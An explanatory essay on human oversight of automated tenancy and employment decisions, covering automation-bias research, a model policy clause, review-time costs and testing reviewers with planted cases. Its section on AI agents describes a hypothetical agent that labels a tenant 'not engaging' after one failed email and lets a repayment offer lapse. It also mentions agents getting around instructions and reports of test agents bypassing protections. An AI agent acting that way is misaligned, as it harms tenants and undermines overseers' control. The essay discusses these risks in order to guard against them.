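Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023 its software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025. They measured gender fairness by comparing similarly qualified men's and women's chances of making a list, expressed as a ratio where 1 means equal chances. If 10 of 100 qualified women and 12 of 100 qualified men make a list, the ratio is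 0.83.

Recruiters who searched by themselves produced fairer lists than the software did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates. This is the most encouraging result in the research on hiring, but the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Jobindex also doesn't know who was eventually hired, and Kaya works for the company.

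The Danish recruiters could do more than approve or reject. They looked at about 106 CVs for each vacancy and could add anyone they liked, and the database hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. An agent who can only confirm or override a "decline" cannot make up for what the software left out in the same way.

The other study, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), reports two field experiments at a recruitment platform where an AI system interviews candidates. Candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of the AI interview were more likely to pass a final interview with a person who did not know how they had been shortlisted, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Two of the researchers have ties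 to micro1, an AI recruitment company. The result suggests that software can give recruiters useful information, particularly about junior candidates with sparse CVs, but it does not show that recruiters notice when the software is wrong.

Human reviewers may become less careful when an employer replaces a mediocre AI tool with an excellent one. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI system but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better system. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

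### Landlords and screening reports

There is less research on landlords, and most of it concerns how they use screening reports rather than whether they catch mistakes in them. TechEquity, a Californian campaign group, found that 37% of landlords relied solely on the screening company's recommendation. These landlords do not review the recommendation, so the question of automation bias in a reviewer does not arise.

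The 37% figure is self-reported. Some landlords may have been reluctant to admit that they never read the report, which would make the figure too low. It is also a share of landlords, not homes, so if large companies behave differently from people who let a single flat, the share of applicants affected could be much higher or lower.

The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers, surveyed tenants' advocates in 2023. Advocates are well placed to describe how a wrong eviction record gets into a report and what happens when a tenant disputes it, because they mostly meet people whose applications have failed. They seldom hear about landlords who noticed the error and offered the flat anyway, so their answers cannot show how common such landlords are.

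Wonyoung So, a housing researcher, studied how landlords read tenant screening reports and found signs that they relied more on the overall score than on the records behind it. This kind of study can isolate the score's influence better than a general survey. But landlords judging a sample report have no rent at stake, and they might read more or less carefully when they have a real flat to fill.

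None of the three shows how many refusals were mistaken, and a landlord cannot easily find out either. A landlord that accepts a tenant who stops paying learns of the mistake within months, but it never hears again of an applicant it refused who would have paid for ten years. A reviewer who learns only from experience will therefore see many reasons to trust a "decline" and hardly any to doubt one. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they reject. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who took part complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the software's had been right.

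### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green was writing about public bodies, but most of the argument applies to landlords and employers too. It runs as follows:

1. Oversight policies allow an organisation to use risky software on condition that a person oversees it.
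2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can judge the software's outputs and correct the bad ones.
3. The evidence shows that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore offer little protection, yet they make flawed software look acceptable.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the overseer and not on those who built or bought the software.

Green concludes that before an organisation starts using the software, it should have to justify using it at all and show that its proposed oversight works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly argues that regulators should not rely on human oversight if it fails to prevent harm in tests.

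The first premise best fits rules under which software recommends a decision and a person approves it. If an officer decides each application from the documents, without a score, she has no machine errors to catch. The problem is then her own errors, as the audit studies of landlords and employers show.

The second premise defines the human reviewer's role narrowly. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as part of fairness, along with correcting bias. That is a good reason to hold hearings, but it doesn't justify appointing a reviewer who only looks for errors and never speaks to anyone.

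The third premise is the one that experiments can test, and it needs a qualification. It holds up well where reviewers have only a score or a recommendation to go on, as in the American and European hiring experiments. But the law students show that people with enough time, some training and direct access to the evidence can catch most of a good system's mistakes. The experiments do not support the assumption that people will do so merely because a policy names them as reviewers. Research since Green's paper has often repeated this point. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026), which cites Green's work, says that oversight "often becomes procedural rather than substantive in practice".

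None of these experiments tests the fourth premise, which is about how organisations behave, but some cases fit it. Uber, for example, defended its dismissals of drivers by citing a human review that it could not prove had influenced anything. How much a policy legitimises software also depends on the law. In the EU, adding a human reviewer can put a decision outside the prohibition on automated decisions, so a company gains a lot by appointing one. In the UK, a private landlord can now legally automate most refusals without a reviewer, so a rule requiring one makes the software look better but seldom changes whether it is legal.

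### Who gets the blame

The reviewer's position illustrates the fifth premise. Suppose the call-centre's personnel system recommends 20 dismissals, and a team manager has an afternoon to approve them, or about 12 minutes for each. She cannot hear the calls and doesn't know that the ratings ignore how difficult a call was. She approves all 20, and one of the dismissed workers later proves that he had been taking the hardest calls.

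The manager signed the file, so she is the only person it connects with the mistake. It does not name the director who bought the software or whoever set the target and allowed one afternoon for the work, though both had more influence over the mistake than she did. The supplier also had more influence, but it can say, as SafeRent and Workday both did in court, that its customer made the decision.

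The employer usually remains legally responsible, so the worker can still bring a claim. The shift of blame that Green describes happens mainly inside the organisation, where it affects what gets fixed. If the employer disciplines the manager but doesn't change the ratings, the next manager will make the same mistake.

Reviewers may also approve a machine's decision because they fear being blamed for a bad override. The Joint Research Centre's interviews with 13 professionals suggest that loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect. The participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer instructions on when to override.

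Green's objection that named reviewers can become scapegoats applies to reviewers who carry the responsibility without the power to stop the process and send the ratings back. If a reviewer has that power and her name is on the file, the worker can see whom to ask and the employer can see who noticed the fault.

### Training, explanations and judging first

Organisations that want better reviewers usually start with training, but the evidence for general awareness training is poor. In the University of Washington experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates appeared about 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. In the European experiment, people did not follow the discriminatory system any less than the fair one, even after a plain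 warning that it could discriminate.

Training in the task itself looks more promising. The law students practised on acceptable and unacceptable cases and could ask the trainer questions. However, both groups had the same training, so the experiment does not show how much the training contributed to their success.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits the two experiments that supplied explanations. The European professionals saw how the software had graded each characteristic, which told them how it reached its result but not whether the result was right. The law students saw the sentence in the file that the answer depended on. A letting agent would probably get little from a screen that shows "reliability: low", and much more from one that lists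 two missed payments and links to the rent ledger, where she might find that the tenant had paid both a week later.

Efforts to reduce over-reliance on AI can also make people rely on it too little. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked whether statements were true. They relied on the AI model too much when they saw its full reasoning. Showing them two outputs that argued for different answers seemed to reduce this over-reliance, but they then did no better than people without help, even on statements the model had judged correctly, possibly because they ignored the model.

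A third approach is to have the reviewer reach her own view before she sees the score. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can defer. *Trusting the Tool* and *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) both cite research showing that such methods reduce over-reliance. *Usable Is Not Enough* adds that people like these methods less than tools that demand little effort. A manager who introduces the method can expect complaints, and some reviewers will enter a token answer to get to the score.

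Judging a case before seeing the software's recommendation also uses up most of the time the software saves, so it suits dismissals better than the first sift of 200 applications. The order may matter less than what the reviewer does next. Jobindex's recruiters looked at the recommendations first and searched afterwards, and they produced the fairest lists. Both methods require the reviewer to do some independent work on each case rather than just click "approve".

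### What organisations report about their own checking

Organisations describe their own checking in far more reassuring terms. In government research cited by the ICO, 84% of UK organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

These figures do not contradict the experiments, because an organisation can check every output and still miss most of the errors. The figures also count organisations rather than decisions, and they cover all uses of AI. A firm that proofreads its AI-written adverts could truthfully say it checks outputs, even if nobody checks its personnel system's decisions about job applicants.

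People may also be unable to report accurately on their own checking. In the European experiment, participants rated how much they had relied on the AI system a few minutes earlier, and their ratings were unrelated to how often they had followed it. A manager reporting on checking across a whole company is unlikely to be more accurate.

Ordinary records do not settle the question either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, notes that a log of acceptances and rejections looks the same whether the reviewer studied each item or rubber-stamped it. The Los Angeles court could easily have answered the government's survey. Its staff reviewed all 92 sampled requests, and all of them went through, including six that should have failed.

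## How to write, staff and test the restriction

In experiments, the reviewers who caught most of a system's errors had time, training in the task and direct access to the evidence. An organisation can write those conditions into its rule. It must settle eight questions, roughly in this order: which decisions it makes, what part software may play in each, who decides, when a decision takes effect, what the decision-maker sees, what protects her if she disagrees with the software, what she records, and who hears an appeal.

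### Listing and sorting the decisions

An organisation will find more of its decisions by tracing what caused the letters, account changes and deadlines that affected tenants or staff last month than by starting with a register of approved tools, such as Thirteen Group's. A register lists tools, but one decision may involve several tools or none. The organisation should also look for cases where nothing happened, since an applicant who never gets an answer has in effect been refused.

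It can then sort the list by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and whether a reviewer could check the software's output against something in the file. When a mistake would be serious, software may advise only if a reviewer could check its output. If nobody could, it should not even make a recommendation, because reviewers who have only a score to go on tend to pass on the score's errors. Software may act by itself when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

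| | Landlord | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to AI | Predicting whether a tenant facing eviction would keep to a repayment plan | Judging from recordings whether a worker accused of misconduct is honest |
| AI may advise | Listing missed payments and pending benefit claims before an officer considers a notice | Summarising attendance records before a manager considers a warning |
| AI may act | Sending a friendly rent reminder | Confirming that an application has arrived |

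The middle row offers much of the benefit. MHCLG Digital (2026), part of England's housing ministry, found in research with councils that temporary accommodation officers spend a lot of time drafting and searching for information. Software that does this work gives them more time for judgement. It can also mislead them, for instance by omitting a hospital letter from a summary, so each item should link to the original document and the officer should be able to browse the rest of the file.

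### Who decides, and from when

The rule should name the job title of the person who reviews each decision, and a deputy for when that person is away. Without a deputy, somebody will eventually ask the supplier to approve cases automatically after 48 hours. Unreviewed cases should wait by default.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI systems, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. It also expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions to reflect this. A team leader whose bonus depends on clearing the queue is a bad choice of reviewer, even if they are well trained.

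Next, the organisation has to set the point at which a decision may take effect. Even without a letter, a refusal takes effect when the landlord offers the flat to another applicant, and a suspension takes effect when the worker's login stops working. The safest control is to make the system that sends notices or closes accounts reject any instruction that doesn't identify an authorised reviewer, because a written rule to wait for approval depends on everyone remembering it.

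### What the reviewer sees

The ICO's draft guidance on handling challenges, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, along with any new evidence from the person affected. It applies to reviews after an automated decision, but a reviewer who decides beforehand needs at least as much information.

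For an arrears case, the first screen could show the rent account, recent contact with the tenant, any benefit claim and any repayment plan. The officer would enter a provisional view and only then see the software's recommendation, with the two or three facts that contributed most to it. The screen should also list what the software did not have, such as letters that staff had scanned but not indexed, so that the officer knows to read them.

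### Overrides, reasons and appeals

Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, summarised the ICO's view at the time as being that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. The ICO also wanted regular monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had assessed its outputs.

A logging rule can unintentionally discourage overrides. The toolkit calls for a log of overrides and the reasons for them. If only overrides need a written reason, approving the AI's decision becomes easier than overriding it. Reviewers should have to give a reason for either choice, and both should take about the same time.

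A useful reason states facts that somebody else can check and the tenant can dispute, such as "Missed September and October; benefit claim closed on 3 October; told me by phone on 12 November that she cannot afford any plan." "Score 38, agree with system" is not useful because it gives no facts about the tenant's circumstances. The reviewer should write the reason herself, because a language model could produce a plausible justification for any outcome, including one she never considered.

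Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear an appeal, because most people are reluctant to find fault with their own recent decisions. The ICO's draft calls for someone "suitably qualified" but does not require a different person. Two partners in a small letting agency could hear appeals against each other's decisions, and a landlord who works alone could swap appeals with another local landlord.

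The draft lets organisations take up to a month to answer a challenge to an automated decision, and two more months if the challenge is complex. That may be fast enough for a disciplinary warning that the employer has put on hold. It is far too slow for a decision about a flat, so landlords need a separate, shorter deadline, such as two working days.

### A model clause

A policy could put the central rule in three sentences:

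> No AI system or other software may refuse or end a tenancy, start legal action against a tenant, reject a job applicant, or discipline or dismiss an employee. Before any of these decisions takes effect, a named member of staff who is free to reach a different outcome must consider the evidence in the individual case and record the reasons. The person affected may ask someone who took no part in the decision to reconsider it. We will suspend the decision until the reviewer answers, unless delay would endanger someone.

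Each phrase has a purpose:

- "Or other software" covers spreadsheets and old scoring programs.
- The list of decisions replaces "significant decisions" or "key decisions", which staff would interpret differently. Each organisation should add others from its own list, such as setting pay.
- "Before any such decision takes effect" rules out a policy of acting first and reviewing on request.
- "A named member of staff" means that the file identifies one person. A committee or "the lettings team" would not do.
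- "Free to reach a different outcome" excludes someone who needs a regional manager's permission to disagree, or who would suffer for disagreeing.
- "The evidence in that person's case" means the documents and the person's own account. A score is not enough, and neither is a check on every twentieth file.
- "Record the reasons" applies to approvals as well as overrides.
- "Someone who took no part in the decision" excludes the first reviewer and any manager who told her what to decide.
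- "Put the decision on hold" keeps the flat or job available while the appeal is heard.

Holding the flat or job open during an appeal is the hardest promise to keep. A landlord with forty applicants for a flat could keep it empty for two days, but an employer that has rejected 199 people for one job may not want to delay the appointment until it has heard all their appeals. The employer could offer applicants an appeal without holding the job open, and say so in the advert.

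An employer that wants software to remove applicants who have no driving licence also needs an exception, because the clause as written forbids this. The exception should name the requirement, because a general exception for "simple eligibility checks" would soon cover credit scores.

### Six hundred arrears flags a month

A hypothetical landlord's arrears system flags 600 tenants a month for legal action, which begins with a formal notice. It flags 90 of them wrongly, perhaps because a benefit payment arrived late or the tenant had already agreed a repayment plan. The clause requires an officer to approve each notice, and the landlord is deciding whether to pay for three minutes of officer time per file or fifteen.

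We assume that officers catch 30% of the wrong flags in three-minute reviews and 80% in fifteen-minute reviews. These rates don't come from research, and a real landlord would have to measure its own. Officers will also stop some notices that should have gone out, so we assume that they wrongly override 10% of the 510 correct flags in both cases.

| Each month | Three-minute reviews | Fifteen-minute reviews |
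|---|---|---|
| Officers' time | 30 hours | 150 hours |
| Wrong flags caught | 27 | 72 |
| Wrong notices sent | 63 | 18 |
| Correct flags wrongly overridden | 51 | 51 |

The longer reviews take another 120 hours, most of a full-time job, and save 45 more tenants from a wrong notice. The extra time works out at 2 hours and 40 minutes per tenant, or about £67 if an officer's time costs £25 an hour. If a wrong notice leads to a possession claim in England, the court fee alone is several times that amount.

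The last row also matters, because if every mistake counted equally, the three-minute reviews would do more harm than good, correcting 27 wrong decisions and reversing 51 right ones. The fifteen-minute reviews would produce a net gain of 21 right decisions. But a tenant who wrongly gets a notice may fear losing her home or borrow at high interest to keep it, while a wrongly stopped notice is usually only delayed, because the system will flag the same tenant again next month.

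Delay still costs money. If the rent is £500 a month and all 51 tenants miss another payment, they will owe £25,500 more in total. The landlord may never recover some of it, and the tenants will find a larger debt harder to clear. Officers can reduce this cost by following every override with a next step, such as a phone call that week and a date to review the account.

The landlord can also use reviewers' reasons to reduce the number of reviewers it needs. Suppose the reasons show that 40 of the 90 wrong flags concern tenants whose benefit reaches the landlord a few days after the rent is due. If the system waits for the payment date before flagging anyone, those 40 disappear. Fifteen-minute reviews of the other 560 flags take 140 hours and catch 40 of the remaining 50 errors. The software change saves ten hours of review a month and protects eight more tenants from errors.

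### Measuring what reviewers catch

Managers often watch the override rate because the software reports it automatically. At the invented landlord, an officer doing three-minute reviews overrides 78 of the 600 flags (13%), of which 27 are wrong and 51 are correct. A much better officer could override 72 wrong flags and only six correct ones. That is also 78 overrides, so the two officers would look identical in a monthly report of override rates.

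The landlord can use planted cases to measure how often officers catch errors. A manager copies closed files, changes the names and inserts a known error, such as a rent payment credited to a neighbour's account or a repayment plan recorded only in an officer's notes. The manager then adds the copies to the normal queue. If the officers find 12 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 30%.

With 12 of 40 cases found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Forty cases are enough to rule out the 80% the landlord was hoping for, but too few to show that this quarter's 30% is worse than last quarter's 40%, or to rank individual officers.

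The manager should plant the kinds of error that came to light in real appeals. If the planted errors are all glaring, the officers will score well and still miss subtle ones. The test also needs files in which the flag is known to be correct, to identify any officer who finds all 40 errors by stopping every notice. The test accounts must not be able to generate a real notice.

The ICO's toolkit lists a related test, "mystery shopping", as an option to consider. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI, testers give her deliberately misleading information to check that her input is meaningful. Unlike planted errors, which test whether she notices a problem at all, mystery shopping tests whether she keeps to a sound judgement under pressure.

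A senior officer can review a random sample of approved notices before they go out, without seeing what the first officer wrote. This gives an estimate of how many errors the system is really making, which planted cases cannot provide. After three-minute reviews, the 522 approved notices would include 63 wrong ones, so a sample of 50 should contain about six. After fifteen-minute reviews, it should contain about two. The senior officer will miss some errors too, so the number found is a minimum. An officer still reviews every file, so this check is not the spot-checking that the ICO considers inadequate. The Austrian court whose ruling Shoosmiths described counted a similar practice, the moderation of decisions, among the controls that meant a system was not solely automated.

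Neither test reveals unequal treatment, because neither compares groups. Suppose an audit finds that the system was wrong about 48 of the 400 White tenants it flagged (12%) and 42 of the 200 Black tenants it flagged (21%). If officers catch 80% of the errors in both groups, wrong notices still go to 2.4% of the flagged White tenants and 4.2% of the flagged Black tenants. Flagged Black tenants are therefore 75% more likely to get a wrong notice, and the landlord has to correct this disparity in the system.

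According to a summary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to test regularly for bias, including monthly reviews. A small organisation will need to combine many months' figures to detect bias. It should also keep data on ethnicity or disability away from the officers who decide cases.

The organisation should decide in advance what happens after a bad result, because by then staff will depend on the tool. The ICO's toolkit recommends setting target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances, reporting results to senior management and having a manual process to fall back on. The landlord might plan to stop using the flags if officers find fewer than 60% of planted errors two quarters in a row. It would then need enough staff to work through the arrears list by hand, which is worth checking before the first test.

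### Letting software approve and people refuse

Some organisations let software accept the straightforward cases and send the rest to a person. This looks like a good compromise, since the software refuses no one. Suppose a landlord with ten new flats gets 200 applications, and its software accepts 120 immediately. At ten minutes each, an officer can read the other 80 in 13 hours and 20 minutes, instead of spending more than 33 hours on all 200.

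If applicants the software accepts can reserve a flat at once, all ten flats may be gone before the officer opens her first file on Monday morning. The 80 people in her queue would then lose their chance, although the landlord could report that its software refused nobody. They will tend to be people with unusual records, such as the self-employed, recent arrivals to the country and those who have always paid rent in cash. Some of them would have been better tenants than the ten who got flats.

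The same thing happens in recruitment when software fills every interview slot with the strongest candidates before the recruiter reads the remaining applications.

The officer may also be suspicious of everyone in her queue, because she knows the software did not accept them. One remedy is to add 20 applicants chosen at random from the 120 the software would have accepted, without marking them. She then reads 100 files, which still halves the work, and her decisions on the extra 20 also check the software's approvals.

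Delay needs a separate remedy. The landlord can hold all offers until the officer has finished, then use a published method, such as a lottery or the date of application, to choose among everyone who qualifies. Applicants would lose the instant answer, which may have been the main attraction for them.

Automatic approval works best when one person's approval takes nothing from anyone else. A landlord could safely let software accept any repayment plan that clears the debt within a published period, or grant extra time to send in documents. Homes, jobs and popular shifts are too scarce for automatic approval, because approving one person can mean refusing another.

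### When an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is software that chooses the steps of a task itself and uses other programs to carry them out. A landlord might tell one to "resolve this month's arrears cases" and give it access to email, the rent accounts and the tenants' records.

Suppose it deals with a tenant whose benefit claim has stalled:

1. On 1 March the agent emails her to ask for proof of the claim. She no longer uses that address.
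2. On 8 March it has had no reply, and changes her record from "awaiting benefit" to "not engaging".
3. On 15 March the deadline for a repayment plan passes, and the agent withdraws the offer.
4. On 22 March it recommends a formal notice. An officer reads that the tenant ignored a request and let a plan lapse, and approves it.

The officer had the authority to refuse and may have spent fifteen minutes on the file, but the agent had created much of the evidence she relied on. Each of the agent's steps was too small to look like a decision, but together they made a tenant with a stalled claim appear unwilling to pay.

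An approval point at the end is therefore too late. A person should also approve an agent's work before it does any of the following:

- sends a message that sets a deadline or warns of a consequence
- makes an entry in someone's record that could count against them
- treats silence as a refusal, or lets a deadline pass to someone's disadvantage
- passes information about someone to another organisation, such as a credit bureau

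In this case, the second point would probably have been enough, because an officer asked to approve "not engaging" could have noticed that the agent had tried only one email address, and telephoned.

The UK government's AI Playbook, a voluntary guide for civil servants, would go further. As Shoosmiths quote it, a person must review any destructive or irreversible action, "such as sending emails or modifying records", before generative AI takes it. If this applied to every message, an officer who had to approve 4,000 routine rent reminders a month would soon stop reading them, and might start approving important messages unread too. A landlord can let the agent send fixed reminders that contain no threats and have the officer review the rest.

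The approval points should be built into the agent's permissions. A note on the ICO's early work on agents, reposted by Mondaq, recommends "least privilege", or giving an agent access only to the data it needs for a defined purpose. The same principle can limit the agent's actions. Blocking its account from issuing notices is more reliable than telling it not to issue them, because the agent might get around an instruction in order to complete its task.

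The officer also needs a record of what the agent did, when, and on what information, with the original messages attached. A summary by the agent saying "tenant contacted, no response" would have hidden the outdated address.

### The ICO's position on agents

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, and that it was now examining AI agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) described this as a strong warning to companies that use AI. So a landlord cannot blame an AI agent for wrongly marking a tenant as "not engaging".

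The ICO had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents in tests had bypassed protections and reached external systems. Neely (*AI agents*, 2026) stresses that these are only enquiries and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. The reports are still a good reason to rely more on permissions than on instructions.

On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November and covered six themes, including accountability and automated decisions. The call creates no binding rules, but the responses will inform the ICO's guidance and its statutory code of practice, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

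Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, five of them about automated decisions. One is about how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages, which is the difficulty in the arrears example. Others concern records that nobody can secretly alter and summaries of what an agent did with whose data. The ICO acknowledged that policy alone could not solve many of these problems.

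The ICO has said who is responsible but not yet how many of an agent's steps a person must approve. In a January report on its early thinking, it said organisations using agents to make decisions about people would need to consider how people can contest those decisions and how humans can intervene effectively. Its plans for 2026/27 include dedicated guidance on agents (ICO (2026)).

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, has also published guidance on agents. The law firm Knights reads it as requiring a human in the loop who proactively checks an agent's decisions. The sentence Knights quotes is milder: "regular human oversight is important to catch mistakes". Periodic checks might satisfy that sentence, but they would not make a tenancy refusal a human decision under the ICO's draft.

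### Supplier contracts

Most landlords and employers buy their software, so they can follow their own rule only if the supplier cooperates. The ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and found that several wrongly described themselves as processors, meaning companies that handle data only on a client's instructions. Some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters. The contracts in these cases were usually vague, and some appeared deliberately broad.

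Shoosmiths note that UK law does not yet force AI suppliers to be transparent with their customers in the way the EU's AI Act does, so public bodies have to secure the information by contract. Private landlords and employers are in the same position. Before signing, a customer should get the supplier to agree to:

- state which company is the controller for each use of the data
- give the main factors behind each score or recommendation, in words a tenant or employee could understand
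- let the customer switch off automatic actions, including approval after a time limit
- allow planted cases and provide the data for comparing groups
- give notice before changing the model
- supply records quickly enough for the customer to meet its own appeal deadlines

Test results apply only to the software version tested, and an update could halve or double the number of wrong flags. Customers often overlook notices of these changes. The landlord should repeat the planted cases after every major update, even one that improves the software, because officers may then become less careful.

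A supplier may refuse some of these terms, citing commercial secrecy. Shoosmiths cite a 2020 Court of Appeal case about a police force's use of facial recognition. The manufacturer would not reveal enough for anyone to test the software for bias. The court called this secrecy understandable, but held that it did not enable the force to meet its equality duty, which the force could not delegate. That duty also binds councils, and other landlords when they carry out public functions. A private landlord has no such duty, but it would still have to defend a discrimination claim without knowing how its own screening worked.

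A small landlord has little bargaining power against a national screening company. If the company will not explain its scores, the landlord can still buy the underlying credit and court records without the score and have an officer read them.

### Tools that nobody approved

A purchasing process will miss AI tools that staff use without going through it. A manager under pressure might paste six workers' absence records into a public chatbot and ask whom to dismiss. The model clause covers this because it still requires someone to consider the evidence, but nobody else will know that the chatbot suggested the name.

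In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) notes that office software, customer systems and browsers that organisations already pay for now also include agent features. Staff may have switched these on without thinking of it as a decision. Heaton advises businesses to ask around, then record what each tool can access, what it can do without asking and who set it up.

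Staff will answer honestly about the AI tools they use only if the answer does not get them into trouble. Tunbridge Wells treats bypassing human oversight as possible gross misconduct, which may deter some people from using unapproved tools and others from admitting that they do. An organisation could start with a month in which staff can report any tool without penalty, and offer an approved alternative for the common uses. Somebody who used a chatbot to shorten letters probably needs a safer one. The organisation can also use the reports to find cases to reopen, such as dismissals where a manager used a chatbot to choose who would go.

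This needs repeating because suppliers keep adding features. Most of the social housing staff interviewed by Williams and colleagues may take oversight for granted. The view that decisions will always require it was one of the study's starkest findings. Williams and colleagues also warn that scrutiny can decline as AI becomes embedded in ordinary applications.

### Consulting tenants and unions

UK data protection law requires organisations that carry out an impact assessment to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, where appropriate. The best time to do this is before the organisation chooses the software, while it can still change the list of decisions or decide not to buy.

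Asking tenants what the records leave out is more useful than asking whether they are comfortable with AI. Tenants who have been in arrears know that a benefit payment can arrive after the rent is due, that letters go to the wrong flat in a divided house, and that people in debt stop opening post. Knowing any of these things could have prevented a wrong flag in the arrears example. The landlord should consult people who have received a notice, since members of a residents' panel may never have been in arrears.

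Unions represent both the members who are subject to the decisions and the members who review them. Those subject to the decisions will want to know which ratings can lead to a warning and how to challenge them. The organisation now proposes to measure the reviewers' work, and a union could reasonably accept planted cases if managers announce the programme in advance, report results for the team as a whole and do not use them in appraisals. The union should also ask for the time allowed per file to be written into the agreement. At the invented landlord, cutting reviews from fifteen minutes to three would save 120 hours a month and require no change to the policy's wording.
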